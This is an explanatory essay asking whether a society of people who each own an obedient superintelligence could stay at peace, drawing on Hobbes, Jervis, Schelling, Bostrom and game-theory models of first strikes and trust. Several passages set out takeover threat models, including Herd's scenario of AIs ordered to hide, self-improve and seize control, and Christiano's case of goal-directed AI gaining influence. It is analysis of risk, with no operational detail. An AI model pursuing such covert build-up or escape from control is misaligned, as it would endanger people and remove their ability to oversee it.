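# Could a society of near-unlimited individual power stay at peace?

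## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Political philosophers have long asked how people can live in peace with no ruler above them, and Thomas Hobbes gave the question its best-known form in the seventeenth century. Scholars of international relations ask much the same about states, which have no world government over them. Advanced artificial intelligence may merge the two questions. Suppose AI gives individuals *very large capability*, meaning that one person, with the tools they command, can produce, discover or destroy on a scale that today takes a state. A society could then consist of people who are each as dangerous as a country. Could they live together without war, and if so, for how long?

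In a society of a thousand such people, each has a personal *superintelligence*, an AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. Each AI is also *intent-aligned*, which means that it reliably does what its owner wants, whatever that is. One owner asks for a cure for a daughter's illness and gets it. Another wants a city under the sea. A third asks for a way to kill the other 999, and the AI works just as hard on that. All thousand start out equal, and no court or army has authority over them.

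This example is simpler than any real future would be. Real power would arrive unevenly, and billions of people would presumably still be without it. Because the machines obey, the example also excludes the danger that AI escapes human control. In September 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, named that as one of the two main risks from AI (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*). The other, too much power in too few hands, remains possible in the example.

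Companies now seriously propose something like the thousand-person society, but with everybody in it. Mark Zuckerberg did so in August 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. Individuals with AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks largely on their own, already do work that once took teams. Doerrfeld (2026), in *One engineer, 50 agents*, reported on a group at Amazon's cloud business where one engineer directs fifty agents. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) covered a software conference where OpenAI's Brian Yang described how agents built ChatGPT's advertising product in six weeks, with no human-written code. Yang also listed ways it goes wrong, including sloppy code and unsafe actions by the agents. Altman told Cheeky Pint (2026), in *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, that a full 3D video game now takes ten minutes to make, and that children of eight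 or ten take this for granted. The gap between what one person and an organisation can do has clearly shrunk, but software is only a part of what a state can produce, and a few large companies still own most of the computers on which these agents run.

### Two meanings of "stable"

People who ask whether such a society would be stable may mean either of two things. In a *stable peace*, no actor gains by attacking. In a *lasting balance*, power does not gradually concentrate among a few holders. The two are easy to confuse, but each can exist without the other.

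Suppose that all thousand people live behind shields that no weapon can break. Nobody gains by attacking, so the peace is stable. Now suppose that everyone's productive power doubles each year, except Anna's, which triples because she has found a slightly better method. Her power relative to any neighbour's grows by half each year, and after a little over seventeen years she has more than the other 999 combined, without having attacked anyone. By then she may well have bought most of the land and energy.

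Now suppose nobody has the shields or the better method. Everyone's machines make ten units of goods a month, and everyone raids a neighbour once a month. In each raid the raider gains three units and the victim loses five, because some of the goods burn. A person who raids once and is raided once ends the month with eight units. Anyone who gives up raiding while the others carry on ends it with five. So everyone keeps raiding, and they all stay equal but poorer than if nobody raided, when each would have ten. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein worry about a similar outcome among AI systems, which they call "long-term ineffectual warfare", in which many superintelligences fight without any of them winning and humanity suffers as a bystander.

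Whether power stays equal is therefore a separate question from whether anyone would dare attack, and an argument about one does not settle the other. The two do affect each other, since somebody who watches Anna pull ahead might prefer to fight her in year two, while the odds are still decent.

### What there is to gain, and what an attack costs

The raids are a *negative-sum* interaction because they shrink the total. In a *zero-sum* interaction, one side's gain equals the other's loss, as when two people want the same island. In a *positive-sum* interaction, everyone can gain. If Anna gives her neighbour Ben a vaccine design in return for a reactor design, each ends up with both designs. Some things stay zero-sum however rich everyone becomes. The value of a *positional good*, such as rank or the tallest tower, depends on having more of it than others, so not everyone can have it.

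A *balance of power* is a distribution of power in which no actor or likely coalition can overpower all the others. Giving everyone equal power does not guarantee such a balance. If six hundred of the thousand join forces, the other four hundred may be unable to stop them.

Much then depends on the *offence-defence balance*, which is how much it costs to attack successfully compared with how much it costs to prevent the attack. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Jervis (1978) proposed testing this by asking whether a state must spend more or less than one dollar on defence to offset each dollar the other side spends on forces for attack. It can be hard to tell which side a technology favours. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that software that finds flaws in other software helps owners repair their systems and also helps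 intruders enter them. Even when the balance favours defence, it protects only people who defend themselves. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that an attacker who spends something has the advantage over a defender who spends nothing, and among a thousand people, a few will probably spend nothing.

Jervis separated the cost of arms from the question of whether it is better to strike with the forces one has or to wait. A *first-strike advantage* is the gain from attacking before the other side does. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, illustrates it with an armed householder who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar simply leave. But each may fear that the other is about to shoot, and knows that the other may fear the same.

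Schelling's payoffs for a case of this kind show how fear alone can lead to an attack. Each side gets 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both do. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 0.5 and the victim loses 0.5. Peace is the best outcome for both. Let *p* be the chance that the other side attacks. Waiting is worth (1 − *p*) − 0.5*p*, or 1 − 1.5*p*, and attacking is worth 0.5 × (1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is one half. If *p* is higher, even a player who only wants to be left alone does better by attacking first.

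The *security dilemma* is a slower version of the same trouble, in which steps that make one side safer make the others less safe. Jervis's example is the British navy. A fleet strong enough to guard British shipping could also raid foreign coasts and cut off foreign trade, whatever Britain intended. How bad this gets depends on the dollar test, which measures how much defence spending it takes to offset a dollar spent on attack. Suppose Ben adds 100 dollars' worth of arms and Anna sees them as a threat. If 50 cents of defence offsets a dollar of attack, she adds 50 dollars, he answers with 25, and the additions keep shrinking, for a combined total of 200 dollars. If it takes 1.50 dollars, the replies are 150, 225 and 338 dollars, and they keep growing.

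*Deterrence* means preventing attack by the prospect of punishment, not by blocking it. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, uses the word more broadly to include "denial", convincing an opponent that an attack will fail, though it adds that countries have tended to rely on punishment. The narrower sense is more useful here because it separates deterrence from defence. A person with no shield may still be safe if everybody knows that their machines would strike back. If each of the thousand could destroy any other, they would be living in what the political scientist Morton Kaplan called a unit veto system, and they would have to rely almost entirely on deterrence for their safety.

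One obstacle to securing peace by treaty is the *commitment problem*, in which a deal that would suit both sides fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it. Anna may sincerely promise today never to use her growing lead against Ben, but Ben has to consider whether she will keep that promise in year seventeen, when nobody can hold her to it. Jervis points out that governments cannot bind their successors or even their own future decisions, since minds change and new opportunities turn up.

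All of this describes a *multipolar world*, one with several or many independent centres of power. The alternative is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a *singleton*, a single decision-making authority at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its supremacy. A world dictatorship would be one, and so would a democratic world republic. The headline in The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* gives an example closer to the AI industry, in which a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips on which AI runs. According to *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), even a moral code could qualify if it spread to everyone, enforced itself and coordinated behaviour worldwide. The thousand could therefore form a singleton without a ruler by adopting such a code.

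### How persons differ from states

Most of these ideas come from the study of states, and it is not obvious that they carry over to persons.

Nine states have nuclear weapons, but a society of near-unlimited individual power would have far more actors able to do great harm. If each actor independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of launching a catastrophic attack in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year would be about 0.9 per cent with nine actors and 63 per cent with a thousand. A level of restraint that keeps a small group fairly safe can therefore be far too low for a large one. Nobody knows the true chance for one actor, and independence is doubtful, since people watch and copy each other.

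Motives also vary more among individuals than among governments. Nearly all governments want to survive, whatever else they want. A thousand individuals could easily include someone who does not, or who cares more about a grudge than about anything punishment could take away.

Orders inside a state also have to pass through other people. Schelling observed that, outside a completely centralised dictatorship, several people take part in a decision, and they differ in their values and in how they judge the enemy. He saw this as a drawback because it makes governments hard to predict in a crisis. But it also gives a minister the chance to object and an officer the chance to refuse. Nobody has that chance when the owner of an intent-aligned superintelligence gives an order, so the machine carries it out even if the owner is in a terrible state of mind.

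Dependence on others gives people reasons to behave tolerably even towards those they dislike. Rulers have always needed soldiers and taxpayers, and most people need employers, customers and neighbours. AI could remove much of that dependence. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that whoever controls all the AIs "does not need humans". He was talking about a future in which one to five companies hold nearly all the power. With a thousand holders, nobody would control all the AIs, but each holder could still grow food, make medicine and build weapons without anyone's help. They might keep trading for profit, but they would not have to.

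People are also more fragile than states. "People are easy to kill", Jervis wrote, whereas a nation can absorb a great deal of ruin, and he thought this was one of the main reasons relations between states are not worse. A country that can survive being cheated or surprised has time to find out what the other side is really doing. A person whom a single strike would kill lacks that margin of safety and has more reason to attack when a threat is ambiguous. Jervis expected a world of small states to suffer more from the lack of a ruler than a world of large ones, and a single person would be the smallest possible state. Shields, hiding places or machines that retaliate after their owner's death might restore some of the margin of safety.

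Some differences between the thousand and states may make war less likely. A head of government can start a war and stay in a bunker while others die, but one of the thousand would be risking their own life. People also have no borders to defend and can move away from a bad neighbour. Jervis noted that people in an ordinary society can make themselves safer without alarming anyone, by putting bars on their windows or avoiding dark streets. Whether the thousand could still do so depends on whether their protective tools are more like window bars, which only protect, or more like the British navy, which could also threaten others.

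### Four views

One view is that equal destructive power among many people ends in attack or catastrophe. Zuckerberg holds instead that power keeps everyone in check if it is spread widely enough. A third view is that abundance removes the reasons to fight. Altman (2025) predicts in *The Gentle Singularity* that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, but he does not conclude that this will bring peace. Others hold, as Bertrand Russell did early in the nuclear age, that only a single final authority can keep the peace. Much of the disagreement is about facts: whether equal power lasts, whether attack beats defence, whether equals can bind themselves to rules, and how armed people without a ruler have behaved in the past.

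## The view that equal destructive power ends in catastrophe

People who expect catastrophe give two arguments. The first is that ordinary people who would much rather live in peace will attack because they fear that somebody else is about to. The second is that even if nearly everyone behaves well, someone will want mass death and have the means to cause it. A remedy for one problem may not help with the other.

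### Fear of being struck first

The argument from fear goes back to chapter 13 of Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes considers people equal in the sense that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by plotting in secret or by joining with others. Since everyone is vulnerable, nobody has reason to give up hope of getting what they want, and two people who want the same thing and cannot share it become enemies.

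Someone who plants a field or builds a good house must then expect others to come and take it, and whoever takes it is in the same danger. Hobbes thinks the most reasonable protection is "anticipation", which means overpowering other people, by force or trickery, until nobody is strong enough to be a threat. He names three causes of quarrel. Competition makes people attack for gain, diffidence (his word for distrust) makes them attack for safety, and glory makes them attack for reputation, sometimes over no more than a word or a smile. Some people enjoy conquest and carry it further than their safety requires, so even those who would be "glad to be at ease within modest bounds" have to expand too. Hobbes thinks they could not survive for long by defence alone.

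A few aggressive people are enough to make many peaceful ones dangerous. A lack of fighting also doesn't prove there is peace. Hobbes compares war to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. By that standard, a thousand people are at war if each keeps a machine ready to kill the rest, even if none of them has ever fired a shot.

Hobbes makes an exception for kings. They also have nobody above them, and they keep their weapons pointed at each other like gladiators, but he thought this caused much less misery than a war between individuals because kings protect their subjects' work. In his account, war ruins individuals because nobody farms, builds or trades when someone may take the results. The thousand might be closer to the kings in this respect. Their machines could go on farming and building throughout a standoff, so they might live in fear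 without being poor.

Seth Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, applies similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Herd expects the first such systems to take orders, partly because the people who run AI projects like power and partly because obedience looks easier to build than good values. The owner of the first one will probably not use it to stop everyone else from building their own, because trying would be risky and perhaps bloody. So the systems spread and soon become able to improve themselves, each version speeding up work on the next. From then on, any owner can order an AI to hide, grow and take over. Herd thinks the first to do it will probably win, and that the result could be extinction or a permanent tyranny if vicious people act while better ones hope for peace.

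Much depends on how fast a hidden build-up could go. Anna, with her slightly better method, needed a little over seventeen years to overtake the other 999 combined. If Ben put everything he had into a secret project that doubled his power every month, while everyone else's doubled each year, he would overtake the rest combined in just under eleven months. Herd gives no such figures, and it is a big assumption that somebody in hiding can grow faster than people who trade openly and learn from each other. If secret growth is slower, the would-be conqueror only falls further behind.

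Herd calls the scenario "frighteningly likely" but not inevitable. After discussing it with readers, Herd thought a handful of superintelligences under a few governments might coexist for a time, though not indefinitely. Herd pointed out that the nuclear standoff has lasted so far with only nine participants. Herd hopes the first people to get such AI will agree to stop it from spreading.

### What would make a first strike tempting

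Fear of a first strike is reasonable only if a first strike would work. In *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, Eli Tyre sets out what would have to be true of the available weapons for one to work. Tyre was mainly worried about AI that escapes human control, but the conditions apply equally to AI that obeys its owner.

At least one way of fighting must favour attack, or favour intelligence so heavily that a slightly cleverer side beats a much richer one. Tyre illustrates the second possibility with two fleets of drones, one run by an AI that scores 100 for smartness and the other by an AI that scores 150. If the duller AI can make up the difference with a few extra drones, resources decide the battle, but if it needs thousands, a small lead in intelligence is worth more than a large lead in wealth. The weapon must also be cheap or possible to develop quietly. Nuclear weapons favour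 attack very strongly, but they need scarce uranium and long, difficult development, which Tyre thinks is why other countries have managed to limit who has them.

Tyre finds it quite likely that some weapon will meet these conditions, mostly because the attacker chooses the weapon. An attacker needs only one front where attack is easier, so a defender has to be safe on all of them. If there are twenty quite different ways to attack, and each has a 95 per cent chance of favouring defence, the chance that all twenty favour defence is only 36 per cent. With fifty ways it is 8 per cent. This treats the fronts as independent, but in practice one good precaution, such as living very far from everybody else, might cover several of them. New technology also keeps changing which fronts favour defence, so a person who is safe on every front this year may not be next year. In Tyre's example, the phalanx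 dominated until the stirrup made mounted knights effective, and the knights dominated until longbows and firearms.

A reader of Tyre's essay objected that very few weapons in history have given the attacker such an advantage. Russia had many ways to attack Ukraine and still failed to crush it. German submarines severely disrupted Allied shipping in the First World War, but Germany still lost. Tyre is unsure what to make of this but offers two replies. First, total war is rare. Aggressors usually want to take something, so they avoid weapons that would destroy it. If Russia had wanted only to annihilate Ukraine, its nuclear weapons would have been enough. Second, very lopsided conflicts end quickly or never start, so the wars that come to mind are mostly those in which neither attack nor defence had a large advantage.

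I think the first reply gives objectors a better argument than their original one. The second is a fair warning about the historical record.

If aggressors seldom want annihilation, a weapon good only for annihilation may tempt few of the thousand. Tyre answers that the motive might change. Someone who attacks to take a neighbour's goods needs them intact, but someone who attacks to keep the neighbour from ever becoming a threat does not. Hobbes called this second motive diffidence, and its strength depends on how much people trust each other.

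### How much trust a large group needs

A simple game shows how the required trust grows with the size of the group. Each player either waits or strikes. If everyone waits, each player gets 10. A player who strikes first gets 4, which might stand for a safe life among ruins. A player who waits while somebody else strikes gets 0. Each player believes that any given other player will wait with probability 0.99.

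With *N* players, the chance that all the others wait is 0.99^(*N* − 1), so waiting is worth 10 × 0.99^(*N* − 1). With two players, waiting is worth 9.9, compared with 4 for striking. With 92 players it is worth 4.007, still slightly more than striking. With 93 it is worth 3.967, so even a person who wants nothing but peace does better by striking. With a thousand players, waiting is worth 0.0004.

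The same payoffs give the highest chance of a strike from any one other player at which waiting still makes sense:

| Number of players | Highest tolerable chance that a given other player strikes |
|---|---|
| 2 | 60% |
| 9 | 10.8% |
| 100 | 0.92% |
| 1,000 | 0.092% |
| 8 billion | about 1 in 8.7 billion |

Each of the 93 players can see that the other 92 are making the same calculation and so also have a reason to strike. This lowers trust below 0.99, which makes the case for striking even stronger.

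Changing the payoffs helps less than raising trust. If the payoff for striking falls from 4 to 1, the largest group in which waiting is the better choice grows from 92 to 230. If the payoff stays at 4 but trust rises from 0.99 to 0.999, that group grows to 916.

The game's weak point is its assumption that a striker gets 4 even if others strike too. If a striker instead got 4 only when nobody else struck, and 0 otherwise, striking would be worth 4 times the chance that all the others wait. Waiting would be worth 10 times that chance, so it would be better however little the players trusted each other. The argument therefore works only if a first strike makes the striker safe from everybody. Killing one neighbour would not do that, because it would leave Ben with 998 others who now have an excellent reason to fear him. Herd's hidden build-up would, because it ends with one person in control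 of everything.

### A trust dilemma or a Prisoner's Dilemma

The waiting game is what game theorists call a trust dilemma. A player who is certain that the others will wait also waits, because waiting brings 10 and striking only 4. Either everybody waits or everybody strikes. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what the players believe about each other. Herd instead describes the situation as a "non-iterated Prisoner's Dilemma" with many players, where "non-iterated" means that they play only once, so nobody can punish a cheat in a later round. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do, so even perfect trust would not prevent attacks. The waiting game would become a Prisoner's Dilemma only if the reward for striking rose above 10, so that conquest was worth more than peace.

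In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) draw this distinction for a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence. They argue that racing would be dangerous even for the winner, who might start a war, lose control of the AI or lose democracy at home. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A side that races alone gets 2, and the side left behind gets 0. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the other side will do the same is above one in nine. They conclude that inspections would not have to be perfect, because holding back never requires certainty about the other side, and it requires less trust as the gap between the good outcome and the bad one widens.

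This argument is persuasive for two states, given Katzke and Futerman's assumptions about the danger, but it is much weaker for large groups. If one racer among a thousand people can ruin the outcome for everyone, then with the same payoffs each person must be 99.8 per cent confident that each of the others won't race, compared with 11 per cent for two states. Katzke and Futerman also expect cheating to be easy to see, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, but Herd worries about people who already have the AI and can build in hiding.

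The thousand would probably include people in both situations. For those who mainly want to be safe, the situation is a trust dilemma. For someone who would enjoy ruling the others, conquest may be worth more than peace, in which case Herd's label is right. The two groups affect each other, as Hobbes saw. If one person in a hundred is a conqueror and nobody can tell which, the correct level of trust in a stranger is 0.99.

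Frightened people and conquerors need different remedies. Frightened people need evidence that the others are not preparing an attack, so inspections and openness help. Protection also helps. If a player who was attacked while waiting still kept 5 instead of 0, waiting would beat striking in a group of any size. Reassurance does not work on conquerors and may encourage them by showing them that everyone else is waiting. They will hold back only if conquest looks likely to fail or to lose them more than they gain.

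YouGov's poll *Button-Pushing Hypothetical* (2026) gives a rough idea of how far people would trust strangers with their lives. It asked US adults to imagine that everyone in the world had to press a red or a blue button in private. If more than half press blue, everyone survives. If less than half do, only those who pressed red survive. Blue got 64 per cent and red 19 per cent, and 17 per cent were unsure. A second group answered the same question with other colours, and 24 per cent of them chose the safe button. The people who chose it preferred certain safety to relying on others. They are not would-be killers, since pressing the safe button is not an attack and would harm nobody if everyone did it. But in the waiting game, even one person who struck for the same reason would be too many for a society of a thousand. Nothing was at stake in the poll, and people might choose quite differently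 if their lives depended on it.

### The rare destroyer

The other argument would apply even without this fear. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines a world with different physics, where Leo Szilard, the physicist who in reality thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers that anyone can cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments might try to keep the discovery secret or ban glass, but Bostrom argues that neither would work for long. Any capable science student could soon destroy a city, and he expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who were merely curious would destroy many.

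Bostrom's hypothesis is that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from acting illegally, the world has no reliable way to solve its common problems, and people have a wide range of motives. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Some people belong to an "apocalyptic residual" who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom thinks such people will always exist, because human characters and circumstances vary so much that some people will do almost anything, however self-defeating. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to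 be confident that it is false.

Bostrom distinguishes this danger from that of a "safe first strike", in which people with normal motives have strong reasons to attack. If only one in a million of those able to launch a nuclear strike would choose to, he writes, it would not be so alarming for a handful of actors to have the ability, but it would be alarming for millions to have it. Weapons that could not end civilisation individually could still do so together. If city-destroying bombs were easy to make, hundreds of people might each use one.

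Let *p* be the chance that a given person causes a catastrophe in a given year, and *N* the number of people able to cause one. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With 8 billion people and a *p* of one in 10 billion, the chance of a catastrophe is about 55 per cent a year, and the chance of getting through ten years without one is about one in 3,000. Keeping the risk to 1 per cent a year would require a *p* of about one in 800 billion.

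With only a thousand holders and the same *p*, the risk would be one in 10 million a year. A small society therefore has much more to fear from mutual suspicion than from the rare destroyer, unless its members are much more dangerous than average. Among 8 billion people, the rare destroyer can be the greater danger. If everybody knew that *p* was one in 10 billion, waiting in the game above would be worth about 4.5, compared with 4 for striking. Peaceful people would therefore be right to wait, but they would probably still face a catastrophe within the year.

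In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2017) uses the same reasoning to estimate how long civilisations last. If *E* is the number of actors who can end a civilisation and *P* is the chance that each of them does so in a given year, the chance of surviving *y* years is (1 − *P*)^(*E* × *y*), and the median survival time is about 0.7 divided by *E* × *P*. Sotos puts *E* at about two today, for the leaders of the United States and Russia. For civilisation to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, each leader can have at most a 0.035 per cent chance of ending it in a given year. With a million actors and a *P* of one in a billion, the median survival time is 700 years, and the risk of collapse reaches 1 per cent within the first ten years.

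Sotos counted people who had published scientific papers on genetic techniques to estimate how many might one day be able to use a dangerous discovery in biology. Almost 180,000 had written five or more in eight years. If all of them could use such a discovery, and each had a one-in-10-million chance of doing so in a given year, society's median survival time would be about 39 years. Sotos says that far fewer people engineer organisms at present, so the count measures relevant training rather than danger.

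The model assumes that actors are independent, that *E* and *P* stay constant and that the first attempt always succeeds. It represents better defences as a lower *E*. Sotos doubts that they would arrive in time, since each new kind of attack may need its own defence, which people would have to invent, manufacture and distribute.

Sotos's claim that survival times get shorter if *P* varies around its average is true when the variation is between people, but wrong when it is uncertainty about a level that everybody shares, which makes survival times longer. In the extreme case of variation between people, a single person who is certain to act makes everyone else's restraint irrelevant. For shared uncertainty, suppose *p* is equally likely to be zero or two in 10 billion. The average is still one in 10 billion, but the chance of a catastrophe in the first year is 40 per cent, not 55, because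 in half of the cases there is no danger.

Catastrophe could happen even without malice. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) imagines 500 people who each have a doomsday button and a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it by accident, which makes the chance of a disaster 99 per cent per decade. An intent-aligned AI would presumably catch a misspoken order, but not one given in a rage.

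### How many people want mass death

The figure of one in 10 billion is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real one. The best evidence is about people who have tried to cause such a catastrophe. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) describes several groups that wanted to end civilisation or kill nearly everyone. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leader hoped to bring on an apocalyptic war, sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and in 1995 it killed thirteen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. RISE, a radical environmental group, wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few chosen members. Kallenborn and Ackerman also think that, among 8 billion people, at least a handful will almost certainly decide that exterminating humanity is the answer to their problems. If even five such people acted within a year, that would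 be about six times as many as one in 10 billion implies.

They nevertheless rate the likelihood of terrorists destroying humanity as extremely low in the near to medium term. One reason is that such an attack is much harder for an individual than for a group, and the members of a group usually have to share the aim. Few belief systems can unite several people around killing everyone. This protection would disappear in a society where each person has a superintelligence, because a lone misanthrope would no longer need to recruit anybody.

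Surveys suggest that destructive feelings are fairly common, but they give little evidence of who would act on them. *Some people just want to watch the world burn* (Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues, 2021) measured "Need for Chaos" in representative samples from Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. About a fifth of people scored high. According to PsyPost (2022), the researchers were somewhat reassured that many of these people imagined rebuilding society's institutions without violence. Arceneaux told Science News, in *Why some chaos-seekers just want to watch the world burn*, that the highest scorers, who want society to burn and beautiful things destroyed, were a small group. Agreeing with a bleak statement in a survey is also very far from killing anyone, so these results cannot give a value for *p*.

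The number of people who would cause a catastrophe also depends on what counts as one. *Who shapes global risk* describes the philosopher Torres's test of who would press a button that instantly killed every human being. Most terrorists would not, since rebels who want to free their country, for example, want their countrymen to survive. But in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres also distinguishes wanting human extinction from wanting to kill a large part of humanity, destroy civilisation or set off an apocalyptic war, and many dangerous people have only one of these aims. Bostrom's threshold, the death of 15 per cent of the population, would include many people who would never press the button.

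Writers who agree that attacks have been rare disagree about why. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a critique of Bostrom, argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk* argues that many people and groups would be motivated to cause one if the technology were widely available, and that technical limits have mostly held them back. The record fits both explanations, since attacks would be rare if people lacked either the will or the means. Aum Shinrikyo had the will and the money but lacked the necessary skill, though it is only one case.

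The specialists Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson, quoted in Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, say that the focus on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" leaves the threats from states and terrorist groups under-examined. A model in *Who Should We Fear More* partly supports them. In the model, a biological catastrophe requires a chain of steps, and a powerful actor is more likely than a weak one to succeed at each. When there are many steps, the culprit is probably powerful, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source. So even if Hersman and Nelson are right about the present, they may be wrong about a society in which an AI carries out all the steps on one person's order.

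The critique of Bostrom also points out that technological development need not continue. That is a reason to think humanity could avoid such a society, but it does not make the society safer for people who already live in it.

A more useful objection is that *p* can change. People who are less lonely, less ill or less humiliated might be less inclined to kill, and a rich society could do a great deal to help them. Bostrom considers stabilising the world by changing the range of human motives, but he thinks this has only limited promise. It seems limited because cutting the yearly risk from 55 per cent to 1 per cent would require *p* to fall to about an eightieth of its value and stay there in every country and every generation. *p* could also rise. Bostrom notes that one attack would make the idea familiar to everybody, which would matter a great deal if each attack destroyed a city and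 left others alive to copy it.

The formula also leaves out what other people might do to stop an attacker. If they are also very powerful, some of them may notice an attempt in time to stop it. If they stop nine attempts out of ten, the yearly risk falls from 55 per cent to about 8 per cent. To bring it down to 1 per cent, they would have to stop 79 out of every 80.

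## The view that widely spread power keeps everyone in check

People who want powerful AI in everyone's hands expect attackers to meet resistance, because an attacker would live among people with equally good tools, most of whom would want the attack to fail. Several prominent people in technology made this case in 2025 and 2026, and the political scientist Kenneth Waltz had earlier argued something similar about states with nuclear weapons.

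### The case for wide distribution

In the essay that Meta published, Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court, even when wrong on the merits. If everybody had one, he says, courts would be fairer than they are today, when one side often has more skill and money behind it. He reasons the same way about computer security. One person with a superintelligent security expert could probably break into almost any system, but if everybody had one, the AIs would find and repair the flaws. Similarly, a single business with superintelligence would beat all its competitors, but the economy would be livelier than it is now if everyone had it. He concludes that people with competing interests "naturally check and balance each other".

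The lawyers are a poor guide to the society of a thousand, because their contest takes place in a court and the thousand have no judges or officials. Each lawyer has to persuade a judge, and the loser pays because officials will collect the money. Business competition also relies on law, which lets a firm undercut its rival's prices but not burn down the rival's factory.

The security example rests on the claim that defence wins when both sides have the same tool, and it doesn't need a court. Zuckerberg thinks this claim will be "definitively true" once AI can make most of the world's code verifiably secure. Until then, owners have to repair each flaw before somebody uses it, and Altman said on Cheeky Pint that he expects many more serious flaws to turn up than even close observers do. Even perfect code wouldn't protect against a biological virus.

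Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and published the essay "Balance of Power" in December 2025, wants to speed up technologies that make defence easier relative to attack. He calls this programme d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" variously for defensive, decentralisation, democracy and differential. Its aim is a free society that can be safe without a powerful centre or a front-runner whom everyone has to trust. Air filters that remove germs from buildings, for example, protect the people inside and threaten nobody. In Jervis's terms, they are more like window bars than the British navy. If such tools covered every serious kind of attack, people would have much less reason to fear being struck first, but somebody would have to develop the tools before the weapons arrived.

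The writer and technologist Ramez Naam, whose family left a dictatorship in Egypt when he was three, fears concentrated power more than dispersed power. In the interview *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) argues that wide access is the best way to let defenders secure their own sites. He would also like AI developers to use their AIs to check one another's. He doubts that one company will end up with everything, since customers can switch between AI models much more easily than between operating systems.

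Earlier in the year, Naam, in *two ai futures to choose from*, put the burden of proof on people who want a single, tightly controlled AI. He conceded that a world of many AIs will have accidents and malicious use, but argued that the printing press and the internet did too and still improved life overall, while concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century. A reader replied that more variety is not always good, citing the example of "a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons".

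The reader has a point, because a technology can do more good than harm for centuries and still be a bad guide to one that lets a single person destroy a city. The plural societies that Naam admires also had police and courts, so their success is weak evidence that people could live in peace without them. His evidence against concentrated power is stronger, but it doesn't show that spreading power widely would keep the peace.

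Altman drew a similar conclusion from how societies work. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, he said in October 2026 that he would rather have "a trillion AIs of slightly superhuman intelligence" join society than one AI with an IQ of a trillion. He thinks society is robust because many people keep each other in check and work together. He had worried that AI was heading towards one centralised mind, but now finds teams of agents that check and compete with each other more promising.

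A trillion AIs would be about 125 for every person alive, but their ability to keep anyone in check would depend on who commanded them. If one company ran most of them and they all obeyed it, they would restrain that company no better than a single AI would. Altman also says that AIs will eventually have to be aligned with the people running them. That would help keep the AIs under control, but they would not refuse a bad order the way a human officer might.

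### Copying a rival's strategy

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gives a more exact reason to expect a majority to keep its share of influence. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019), he imagines that AI with goals of its own controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99. If the humans divide into 99 groups, each as large and as capable as the AI, every group can copy whatever the AI does to gain influence, such as making money in a new business. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so humans keep their 99 per cent.

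The influence has to be flexible, like money, so that people can decide later how to use it. Christiano took the symmetry argument from Jessica Taylor, whose proofs cover only narrow kinds of game. He doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, but he considers it close enough to be a sensible starting point.

People can copy only the methods they know about, and copying does not undo a lead. In the example of Ben's secret project, suppose the other 999 people discover after six months how he doubles his power every month, and all adopt his method at once. The shares of power then stop changing, but Ben's has already grown from 0.1 per cent to 4.3 per cent. If they discover the method after ten months, he has about 37 per cent.

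Spreading power widely also protects majorities better than it protects individuals. Christiano points out that a majority can copy a minority's strategies, but not the reverse. If six hundred of the thousand decide to trade only with each other, the remaining four hundred can form their own bloc, but it will be smaller and probably poorer. Its members could fall steadily behind even if no one becomes a dictator.

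Christiano lists eleven ways copying could fail. Several would favour some values over others. Powerful AI might be possible only with certain goals, later generations may not want what their ancestors wanted, institutions could pursue aims of their own, and some ideologies may be easier to spread by persuasion. He considers the difficulty of giving AI the right goals the most important exception, but it doesn't arise in the example of the thousand, whose AIs obey them. He also mentions that civilisations like ours might exist in simulations, though he sees no obvious way this would prevent copying.

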